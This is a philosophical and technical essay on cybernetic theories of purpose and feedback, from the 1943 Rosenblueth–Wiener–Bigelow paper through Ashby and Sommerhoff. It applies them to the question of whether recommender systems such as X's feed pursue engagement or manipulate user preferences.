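# Goal-directedness as feedback control, and whether recommender systems pursue engagement

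## Feedback loops, goals and how a recommender works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user from a large stock of items. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You page and the main feeds of Facebook and X. People who use these services often say the feed "wants" to keep them watching. They may mean it as a figure of speech, like a driver who says the car doesn't want to start. But it could also be a fair description, if the system keeps people watching and would still do so if circumstances changed. Since 1943, when a short paper defined purpose in terms of feedback, cyberneticians and control theorists have proposed ways to distinguish the two cases by behaviour alone, without settling whether the system has a mind.

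The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object that it suits technology companies to portray their algorithms as "great beasts roaming the land", because the companies can then take credit for what people like and avoid responsibility for harm. Arvind Narayanan, in the institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), thinks engineers really have very little control over the effects of these systems, because the effects arise from software and users acting on each other. Both can be right, since a company can choose what its feed optimises and still fail to foresee what follows. A question about what the feed "wants" could therefore be about the software or about the firm that runs it, and the answers may differ.

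### Thermostats and runaway loops

A thermostat has all the parts of a simple control system. Its thermometer is the sensor. The temperature someone set, say 20 degrees, is the reference value, and the error is the difference between the reference value and the sensed temperature. The heater supplies the action. Anything else that would change the temperature, such as an open window, is a disturbance. The loop closes because the heater changes the temperature that the thermometer reads next.

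Suppose the heater corrects half of the error every ten minutes. (Most household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but this version makes the arithmetic easy.) A gust of cold air takes the room down to 16 degrees. Ten minutes later the room is at 18, then 19, then 19.5. This is negative feedback, because the system's output reduces the error. Loop gain measures the size and sign of the response after one trip around the loop, relative to the original change. Here a drop of 4 degrees produces a rise of 2, so the loop gain is −0.5. A negative loop gain can also make the error grow. With a gain of −3, in a system that can cool as well as heat, the same drop would produce a rise of 12 degrees and leave the room 8 degrees too hot. The next correction would leave it 16 degrees too cold.

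Imperfect control also counts as control. If the open window cools the room by one degree every ten minutes, the half-correcting heater holds it at 18 degrees instead of 20. Without the heater, the room would keep cooling towards the outside temperature.

Positive feedback enlarges the change that caused it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a toy example with a single topic. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and each item that the recommender shows pulls the opinion a little towards itself:

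new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × item

The recommender shows an item of value 1 to every user above 0.5 and an item of value 0 to everyone else, on the assumption that people engage with what they already agree with. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 move to 0.568 and 0.432 after one round, about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten, and about 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty, so the gap between them grows from 0.04 to about 0.88.

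Looked at alone, the user who started at 0.52 behaves rather like the room. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, just as the heater closed half of the remaining distance to 20. But a disturbance shows that 1 is not a reference value. If a conversation with a friend lowers this user's opinion from 0.83 to 0.45, the recommender switches to items of value 0 and the opinion falls towards 0, whereas the thermostat would have brought the room back to 20. Steady movement towards an end state is therefore weak evidence of a goal, and the response to a disturbance matters a good deal.

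A thermostat is a regulator, which holds a variable at a reference value. When people accuse a feed of wanting engagement, they usually mean that it is a maximiser, which raises a variable as far as it can. A maximiser has no reference value, so it has no error in the thermostat's sense.

### One recommendation, step by step

Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Narayanan defines it more narrowly, as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and this definition helps explain why companies rely on it. A company may care about advertising revenue or contented users, but it has no good way to connect either to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Reactions to the post arrive at once, so the company uses engagement as a proxy for the goals it can't measure on that scale.

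X (2026) has published code for its For You feed, so we can trace how it handles a request. When a user opens the app, the software fetches a record of what they recently liked, replied to and shared, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from followed accounts. To find posts from other accounts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors.

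Candidate retrieval exists mainly for speed, since a large model can't score millions of posts while someone waits. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives about 500 as the typical number of posts left after retrieval. For the version of X's system that the company published in 2023, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives roughly 1,500, before a simpler model reduced the number. At LinkedIn, a few hundred posts reach the ranking stage, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026).

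Next, a trained model called the ranker scores the candidates. For each post, X's ranker estimates the probability of each of fifteen reactions. Most are reactions the company wants, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a pause to read. Others are complaints, in which the user marks the post as uninteresting, mutes or blocks its author, or reports it. The model's output is these fifteen probabilities, though X describes it as "understanding your engagement history". *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, calls this kind of reasoning "actuarial". Like an insurer using accident rates, the ranker predicts what one person will do from what similar people did with similar posts.

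The forecasts are poor for any one person. Narayanan reports that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. He attributes this to people being unpredictable, and thinks the algorithms do much better in the aggregate.

Engineers train such models for accuracy, as Thorburn and colleagues point out. Correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a like, so nothing in the pipeline up to this point favours engagement.

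The preference enters at the scoring step, where the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results. In X's 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 2% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34 on these three reactions. A second post with a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply would score about 0.27, so the first post would rank higher. In August 2026 X published new weights in which, Li and Gao note, a reply counted for 5.0. With that reply weight and the other two weights unchanged, the scores become 0.17 and about 0.23, so the second post ranks higher even though the predictions are the same.

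I think Li and Gao are right to distinguish forecasting a reaction from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform.

According to Thorburn and colleagues, people in the field use "optimizing for engagement" to mean including engagement terms in this sum. They add that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The sum usually has other terms too, such as a penalty for posts that a classifier flags as low-quality news.

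The system sorts items by score, then adjusts the ranked list. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author so that a single account doesn't fill the screen. The platform then inserts advertisements, shows the user the result, and logs what the user does with it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

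### Three loops at different speeds

The log closes the circle, but it does so along several routes.

In the serving loop, a user's reactions become inputs to the ranker and change the next recommendations within seconds or minutes, while the model stays fixed. Someone who lingers over two videos about bread may see more bread videos at the next refresh, because X's software fetches the user's recent history with each request.

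In the training loop, engineers use the logged reactions to update the ranker's internal weights (the numbers inside the neural network, not weights like the 13.5 for a reply), typically over hours or days. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, divides this cycle into collecting data from users, learning from the data and serving the results. The model learns only from reactions to items users saw, which earlier versions of the system largely chose. This can create positive feedback. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how popular items get more exposure, collect more reactions and so look still more relevant. Training also includes a correction, since each update reduces the gap between predicted and observed reactions, but a ranker can shrink that gap while engagement falls.

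In the company loop, staff run A/B tests, in which they try a change on a random group of users and compare them with a control group. They keep the change if it improves the metrics they have chosen, and the loop takes weeks or months. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement. Narayanan writes that six months is too long for most tests, though companies run a few for longer. In one of these, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A team that stopped the test early would have kept the extra notifications, even though they reduced the engagement it wanted to increase.

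Another of Narayanan's cases looks more like the thermostat. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world". The model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version instead. It was the company, not the ranker, that detected the fall in a metric and acted to reverse it.

The scoring formula can change quite fast. According to Mick's reading of X's public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on a predicted "not interested" response moved from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps. The code doesn't show whether tests on users prompted any of these changes. The border between the loops also isn't always sharp, because some platforms use algorithms that run small experiments and adjust the system automatically.

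### Three claims about engagement and preferences

Critics of recommenders often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the system raises engagement. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have a ranked feed with people who have an unranked one. Cunningham reports that in such experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back. This could happen without any change in what they like, because a feed that is better at finding bread videos for people who already love bread will raise engagement.

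Another claim is that the system changes users' preferences, meaning broadly what they like or believe. A preference shift is any such change that recommendations cause, whether or not it serves the recommender. Turning on X's algorithmic feed may move users' political opinions in a conservative direction, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release on a study of nearly 5,000 users. That would be a preference shift, but it would still be unclear whether it made anyone use X more or played any part in how X selected posts.

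The strongest claim is that the system changes users' preferences in order to raise engagement. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks will change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than just showing them what they like to click on. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this "pretty bold and surprising" and asked what supports it.

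"In order to" needs a meaning that doesn't presuppose a mind. From here on, "preference manipulation" means a preference shift produced by recommendations that were selected because the shift raises later engagement. To test for it, we ask whether the system would have selected the same items if the shift had made no difference to later engagement. By this test, the recommender in the toy model of opinions shifts preferences without manipulating them. It drives users to the two ends of the scale, but it would have selected the same items anyway, because its rule depends only on where each user stands now.

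A system could pass that test in one loop and fail it in another. Suppose a ranker predicts only immediate reactions, and staff compare two versions of it for two months. One version happens to change what users like in a way that brings them back more often. The staff see only the return visits, and they keep that version. Neither the ranker nor anyone at the company planned to change users' tastes, but the company loop still selected that version because of the change.

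## The 1943 definition of purpose and the objections to it

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where to aim. A shell takes time to arrive, so the device had to predict where the aircraft would be by then. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell needs 20 seconds, the gunner must aim two kilometres ahead of it. The project was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that closes the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, was convinced that the same analysis should cover machines, animals and people.

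In their seven-page essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to rescue teleology, the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to need a cause that came after its effect. If a cat runs in order to catch a mouse, a capture that hasn't happened yet seems to explain the running. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought scientists had been right to give up backward causation but wrong to discard the useful idea of purpose too.

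"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. An observer records only the object's input, which is any outside event that modifies it, and its output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings. The paper calls this approach behaviouristic and contrasts it with a functional approach, which studies internal structure. An observer who looks only at inputs and outputs can see both a cat and a torpedo close in on a moving target, though an anatomist would find little in common between them.

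### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour by a series of two-way divisions, the first between active and passive. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but keeps the concept on the grounds that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink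 from a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. The paper argues that physiologists couldn't reproduce a voluntary act by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the electrode triggered the output without triggering a purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines are purposeful. People build roulette wheels to give results that have no aim. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers itself towards the ship, and the paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful". Much of the later dispute is about whether this contrast between the gun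 and the torpedo can support the conclusions the paper draws from it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it involves feedback, a word engineers used in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input, as in an amplifier where the returned signal adds to the original one. The narrow sense is negative feedback, like the thermostat's. For example, a torpedo heading 30 degrees to the left of its target turns right by some fraction of those 30 degrees, and then measures again. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which the object responds to the difference between its present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

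With that restriction the puzzle about time goes away, since the 30-degree error exists now even though the collision doesn't. (The authors put it more strongly and more obscurely. They held that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality".)

The main examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" are a snake striking at a frog and a frog striking at a fly. These strikes are so fast that a nerve impulse from the eye would probably arrive too late to alter them. The paper also describes a machine that is set to hit a glowing object but can't sense light.

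Continuous feedback is more effective than a single strike, particularly when the goal moves, but it can also produce very clumsy behaviour. A machine that steers by light towards a moving lamp may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and swing back even further, as the thermostat with a loop gain of −3 did. Delay can have the same effect. A correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving, so feedback meant to be negative becomes positive at that frequency.

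Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a striking likeness between a machine with undamped feedback and patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when asked to carry a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the patient swings the hand more and more widely as the glass approaches, and spills the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their vocabulary was supposed to prove useful by producing hypotheses of this sort, which apply ideas about machines to animals.

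The last division is between behaviour that predicts and behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting where it will go. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because it can judge distance from a scent but not time. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which is first-order prediction, since the cat has to foresee one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes prediction of a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that a rat or a dog can't manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of the difference between people and other mammals.

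In this scheme, prediction refines behaviour that already has a goal and corrects its errors. A forecast alone, such as a ranker's estimate that someone will like a post, doesn't qualify as purposeful.

### The snake's strike

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Yet it then immediately describes purposeful behaviour that has no feedback. Nahas (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Organisms as Agents*, attributes this inconsistency to two uses of the word "feedback". On this reading, all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal to start it, while teleological behaviour needs such signals throughout. A frog striking at a fly, for example, needs only the initial signal, because nothing it sees after the strike begins affects the movement.

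This works for the frog, but not for the machine that can't sense light, because no signal from the glowing object reached it. Somebody else saw the object and pointed the machine at it, so the machine is very hard to distinguish from a gun, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had already said that hitting a target isn't intrinsic to a gun. The paper would lose little without the example.

Another solution is to watch for longer. A snake that misses may strike again at a better angle. It doesn't correct its movement during either strike, but it uses the error from the first to correct the second, so its behaviour shows feedback over a minute but not over a tenth of a second. Anyone asking whether behaviour is under feedback control should therefore specify the period. For a recommender, this could be one trip around the serving loop or one around the company loop.

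### Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised the 1943 definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to surroundings, a perfectly still object, such as a rock beside a busy road, "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This is a minor problem, because the rock supplies no energy and so its behaviour can't be classed as purposeful.

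Taylor's objection to the word "correlation" is stronger. The word appears only once in the 1943 essay, without a definition, and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. But nearly every process leaves its object in some relationship to something. Nahas recounts two of Taylor's examples. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, it would then count as purposeful, because it has reached a final condition that coincides with an event. A roulette wheel would also count as purposeful once somebody had added a weight to it.

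These two cases are not equally good. The weighted wheel tends to come to rest in the same position however hard the croupier spins it. The clock stopped at midnight by coincidence, and if its spring had broken an hour later it would have stopped at one o'clock. The 1943 definition needs, but lacks, a requirement that an object reach the same final condition from many different starting points. That requirement would exclude the clock and keep the wheel.

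Taylor also objected that some goals don't exist. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, and if there is no Grail, they can't have been moving towards a correlation with it. Even the torpedo is a doubtful example, because its goal seems to be the destruction of the ship, which lies in the future, rather than the ship itself.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful. As Nahas notes, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, and they put the compass needle there as well. A needle pushed aside swings back towards north using energy from the surrounding magnetic field. After this concession, "purposeful" covers a good deal of ordinary physics, so the distinction between goal-directed systems and other physical systems has to rest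 mostly on the narrower class of behaviour controlled by error.

Rosenblueth and Wiener did not concede the main point. They insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", not from studying the acting object's structure or speculating about it. They asked the reader to imagine a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They thought it would make no important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls guided it. They were making a claim about method, not suggesting that the sensors had thoughts. They held that scientists could study a machine with any method that is fruitful for studying human and animal behaviour.

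The man on the road has reason to agree, because whether he should dodge or get behind a wall depends on how the car responds to his movements. He can ask later who or what is controlling it.

In a rejoinder, Taylor granted one of their complaints, that he had never said what he himself meant by purpose. He now defined behaviour as purposeful if the one who behaves desires some future state of affairs, believes that the behaviour will help bring it about, and acts accordingly. The desire and the belief needn't be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor regarded behaviour as evidence of a purpose, not as the purpose itself. He accepted that we have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but said that we don't usually discover our own by watching ourselves.

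He also objected that an observer can pick almost any result of a machine's operation and call it the goal. When we pick a sensible one, we may be drawing on our knowledge of what people build such machines for. For example, Rosenblueth and Wiener stipulated that the car had the clear purpose of running the man down, but a driver who wanted to frighten him, or to return his dropped wallet, might follow the same path for the first hundred metres.

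Referring to error doesn't remove this difficulty, because an error is a distance from something. In the 1943 wording, it is the distance from the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so somebody has to supply that interpretation before anyone can measure the error. Feedback can show that an object is correcting its course towards a goal only after someone has proposed the goal.

The reply still supports a rule about evidence. If a pattern of correction justifies ascribing a goal to a driver whose mind we can't see, the same pattern should be some evidence of a goal in a machine. It would be odd to set a stricter standard for the car with sensors only because it has no driver. But the rule leaves open how much evidence is enough and how to choose between goals that fit the path equally well. The control theorist William Powers, who also objected to the way Wiener had drawn the feedback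 loop, thought that arguments of this kind had not settled the matter because they were "all qualitative" (Powers, 2022).

### Missing goals and too many goals

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler generalized the worry about the Grail. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but the mouse left yesterday. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, yet there is no mouse to send it signals or for it to move closer to. If purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal, the cat's waiting would have a purpose only when a mouse is in the hole, even though the cat does the same thing when the hole is empty.

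The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had met the same difficulty four decades earlier. Someone hunting for a pin isn't hunting for any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin in the room. According to Nahas, Perry answered that the pin is only the hypothetical complement of the search, as a lock may imply a key that nobody has cut. But an observer can't find a hypothetical pin in the surroundings, so Perry had to place the purpose in some "propensity" inside the searcher, a term he never explained very clearly.

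Engineers have a more definite answer, which is that the goal can be a standard stored inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 16 compares a signal from the actual room with its stored setting. It doesn't need a signal from a room at 20 degrees, since no such room exists yet. A cat could likewise carry a standard for what it must see or smell before it stops waiting, so it could wait for a mouse even when there is none.

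Rosenblueth and colleagues had wanted to identify goals without examining a system's internal mechanism. With this repair, an observer has to infer the internal setting from behaviour or look for it in the mechanism. That seems an acceptable drawback, but the repair also means giving up "signals from the goal" as a description of feedback.

Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour may suit several outcomes when we would call only one of them the goal. Suppose the cat's owner rewards it with milk for guarding the hole. Crouching there improves its chances of getting a mouse and of getting milk, but we may still want to say that it is after the mouse. The same problem arises with the torpedo. If it steers by the noise of a propeller, every correction brings it closer to the propeller, the hull and the captain's cabin, so an observer can describe it as correcting its error with respect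 to any of them.

Sometimes we can tell which candidate is the goal. If the ship drops a decoy that makes propeller noise and the torpedo turns towards the decoy, it was steering by the noise, not the hull. But we can't tell which it was following from its path if the noise always comes from the hull. The problem of multiple goals remains in such cases, and it is a practical one wherever several quantities normally rise and fall together, as watch time and advertising revenue might on a video platform.

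Neither repair supports Taylor's proposal that the torpedo's goal is to destroy the ship, because nothing in the steering measures destruction. A torpedo with a dud warhead would follow the same course and hit the hull without exploding, and its guidance would have worked perfectly. The people who launched it wanted to destroy the ship, and they used a machine that steers by noise because noise was a convenient proxy for what they cared about.

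### What counts as a loop

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, argued that whether a system has feedback depends on how the analyst divides it into variables. Both sides of the debate had assumed they could tell which systems contain feedback. Wimsatt observed that Taylor, Scheffler and others had attacked the 1943 essay's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", but had accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition.

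A cup of tea shows the problem. Take a house with the half-correcting heater from before, and add a cooler that works the same way. If T is the temperature and the setting is 20 degrees, the rule is:

next T = T + ½ × (20 − T)

If a cup of tea at 80 degrees sits in a room that stays at 20 and loses half of its excess heat every ten minutes, it cools to 50 degrees, then 35, then 27.5. The cup follows the same equation as the house.

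One analyst might describe the cup with two variables, its temperature and its rate of heat loss. A high temperature increases the heat loss, and the heat loss lowers the temperature, so there is a closed loop with a gain of −½. Another analyst might multiply out the equation and get

next T = ½ × T + 10

which looks like simple decay, with no error term and no loop. Both are correct. And since the house obeys the same equation, the second analyst can make its feedback disappear in the same way.

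Taylor's own paraphrase of negative feedback has this problem. He suggested that an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. The cup of tea meets this condition, because losing heat reduces its tendency to lose heat. Since the paraphrase does not mention a goal, it applies to the tea as well as to the torpedo.

The cup and the house differ in their physical arrangement. In the house, the temperature acts on a thermometer, which is wired to a switch that controls the heater. Cutting the wire stops the correction but leaves the walls, the weather and the heater unchanged. Someone can also turn the dial to 22 without changing anything outdoors. The cup has no such wire or dial, and its "setting" is just the temperature of the room.

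Wimsatt's point means that anyone who claims to have found a feedback loop must name its variables, but it doesn't make feedback a matter of taste. The claim is much stronger if the variables correspond to parts that one can alter separately. This is a problem for a strict behaviourism that looks only at inputs and outputs, because a record of temperatures alone may not distinguish a temperature-controlled room from a cooling drink. Software is easier to study in this way because an engineer can freeze one component and leave the rest running.

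### Purpose borrowed from the maker

Many readers of the 1943 essay have felt that any purpose a torpedo has must really belong to the people who built it to sink ships. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this objection its best-known form in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. According to Nahas, Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying out a purpose of one's own. By that distinction, a torpedo only serves a purpose, as a knife does, however cleverly it steers.

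Jonas argued that when a pilot steers a ship, the purpose is clearly in the pilot, and the ship is an instrument. If a steering mechanism replaces the pilot, a cybernetician has to locate the purpose in the whole system of sensor, rudder and the connection between them. By the same reasoning, the pilot and the ship must already have formed a single purposive whole, which Jonas thought plainly wrong. It would not help to locate the purpose in the feedback between the pilot's eyes and hands, because that feedback explains how the pilot holds a course but not why anybody wanted to reach the destination.

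The pilot may only be following orders, in which case the purpose belongs to a commander, and we can ask the same question about the commander. For Jonas, the regress stops only at a being that has concerns of its own, and he thought that all living things have at least one. An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing. Its survival therefore depends on what it does, and this gives it a goal that doesn't come from anyone else.

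Nahas generalises the objection, arguing that a goal must belong to an agent. An artefact's purpose is a relation between the artefact and someone who makes or uses it, and so depends on something that has purposes in its own right. Nahas thinks cybernetics went wrong by trying to understand organisms on the model of artefacts, when artefacts can be understood only through the organisms that use them. On this account, an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life through many activities that fit together over its life cycle.

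The cybernetic answer starts from the contrast between the gun and the torpedo. Both have makers, and both serve the purposes of whoever fires them. But a gun can't change the bullet's path after firing, while a torpedo keeps correcting its course. When Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, they were describing this difference in how it operates, which doesn't depend on its origin. Suppose the torpedo loses the enemy's propeller noise, picks up the noise of the submarine that launched it, and turns round. Its makers didn't want this. If the only purpose involved were theirs, it would be hard to explain why the torpedo is correcting its course so accurately towards their own side.

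This seems right. A machine can pursue a target that nobody intended it to pursue, and people in its path need to know what that target is. But this doesn't show that anything matters to the torpedo, so Jonas could accept the whole account of its steering and still deny that it has a purpose in his sense. He and the cyberneticians disagree partly about what the word "purpose" should mean. Nahas says that an account of purpose should preserve the core of the word's ordinary meaning, while the cyberneticians were willing to give up some of that meaning to get a term they could use in the laboratory.

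The remaining disagreement is about self-maintenance rather than having a maker. According to the 1943 essay, the best possible model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory. If a synthetic cat ate, slept and hunted like any other, Jonas would presumably have to grant it purposes of its own, because it would have to keep itself alive. This would be so even if its maker had built it to catch mice. His complaint that existing machines have only borrowed purposes therefore follows from their lack of self-maintenance.

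One can also doubt that self-maintenance is enough for purpose. In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as systems that continually produce the processes that produce them. Nahas observes that this definition meets many of Jonas's conditions. But Maturana and Varela concluded that talk of purpose was unnecessary even for organisms, since one could describe how they work without it. Someone who doubts that torpedoes have goals can doubt the same of bacteria, and Nahas acknowledges that an account of biological organisation doesn't by itself justify reintroducing purpose.

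Perry accepted that a thermostat maintains an equilibrium, but he thought it meaningless to say that it acts *for the sake of* the equilibrium. Acting for the sake of something, in his view, required learning. An animal that tries one way of getting food, fails, tries another and keeps the one that works has a standard of success that persists while its methods change, so we can separate its end from its means. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it has only one method and never changes it. A machine that learns might pass, even without a metabolism and regardless of who built it.

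Jonas's argument is most convincing in cases of malfunction. He pointed out that we call the cerebellar patient's spilled water a failure because the patient wanted to drink. The cyberneticians can reply that the hand missed the mouth, which is an error whether or not anyone minds. But suppose a worn part shifts a thermostat's setting, so that it holds the room at 25 degrees while the dial shows 20. Judged by its behaviour, it is a sound regulator with a goal of 25, because it promptly corrects every departure from that temperature. The people in the room will say it is broken and that its goal is 20, but they can say so only because they know what they wanted from it.

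## Finding what a system controls by disturbing it

Someone who had never seen the dial could discover that the broken thermostat holds the room at 25 degrees by opening a window, then lighting a stove, and seeing the temperature return to 25 each time. From the 1950s on, several biologists, philosophers and engineers based definitions of goal-directed behaviour on this kind of experiment. They looked for something that stays the same when an outside influence ought to change it, whereas the 1943 definition started with a final state.

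### Essential variables and the homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a brain made of ordinary physical parts could learn to behave in ways that keep an animal alive. He began with "essential variables", which must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does him no harm, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30, he will soon die. An observer can find these variables without knowing any physiology, by changing one variable at a time and seeing whether the animal recovers or turns into something very different.

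Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. When blood glucose falls too low, the liver turns its stores into glucose and the animal gets hungry. When blood glucose rises too high, the liver takes some out of the blood and the kidneys excrete some. Ashby applied the same definition to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it or walk into it. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and further away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a comfortable temperature.

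The cat's movements are ordinary negative feedback, but it had to learn them as a kitten. Ashby explained this learning with a second, slower process. While the essential variables stay within their limits, the system's internal settings don't change. If one goes outside its limits, a setting jumps to a new value, and the jumps continue until the feedback works again. He called such a system ultrastable.

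Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet. The position of each magnet determined an electric current, which pushed on the magnets of the other three units. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and with others they moved further away. When a magnet swung out by about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. In one trial with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection, so that the feedback drove the magnet away from the centre. The switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded.

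This comes close to the learning that Perry had demanded, since the homeostat drops methods that fail and keeps one that works. The homeostat also shows that the size of a disturbance matters. Ashby pointed out that if a mechanic connected an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot would keep making every roll worse, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the roll was large enough to change its settings. A small push would not distinguish the two machines, because both would make the roll worse.

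But Ashby defines adaptation in terms of stability, and many things are stable. His first example of stable equilibrium is a cube resting on one of its faces.

### Directive correlation, persistence and plasticity

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a condition that he called directive correlation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate his scheme with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may fly past at one angle or another, and the wind may blow from either side. Sommerhoff called such a source of variation a coenetic variable, meaning a common cause, because it affects both the flight of the bird and the aim of the hunter. Write d for its value, s(d) for what the bird and the shot then do, r(d) for what the hunter does, and z for the outcome. The hunter's aim is directively correlated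 with the rest of the situation if

z(r(d), s(d)) is a hit for every d within some range

The condition must hold for every d, so one success is not enough. A hunter who fires with his eyes shut may hit a pheasant, but he would have missed if it had come from the other side. The same requirement excludes Taylor's stopped clock.

Directive correlation doesn't require an error. Conant and Ashby report that when ice-cold air blows past a cow, her brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in her skin detect the cold and her body produces more heat before her blood has cooled. They considered error correction a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method of regulation, since an error has to occur before the correction can start.

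*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's two signs of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means the system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means it makes internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If someone drinks a lot or sweats heavily, the kidneys change how much water they remove and the muscles change how much they release.

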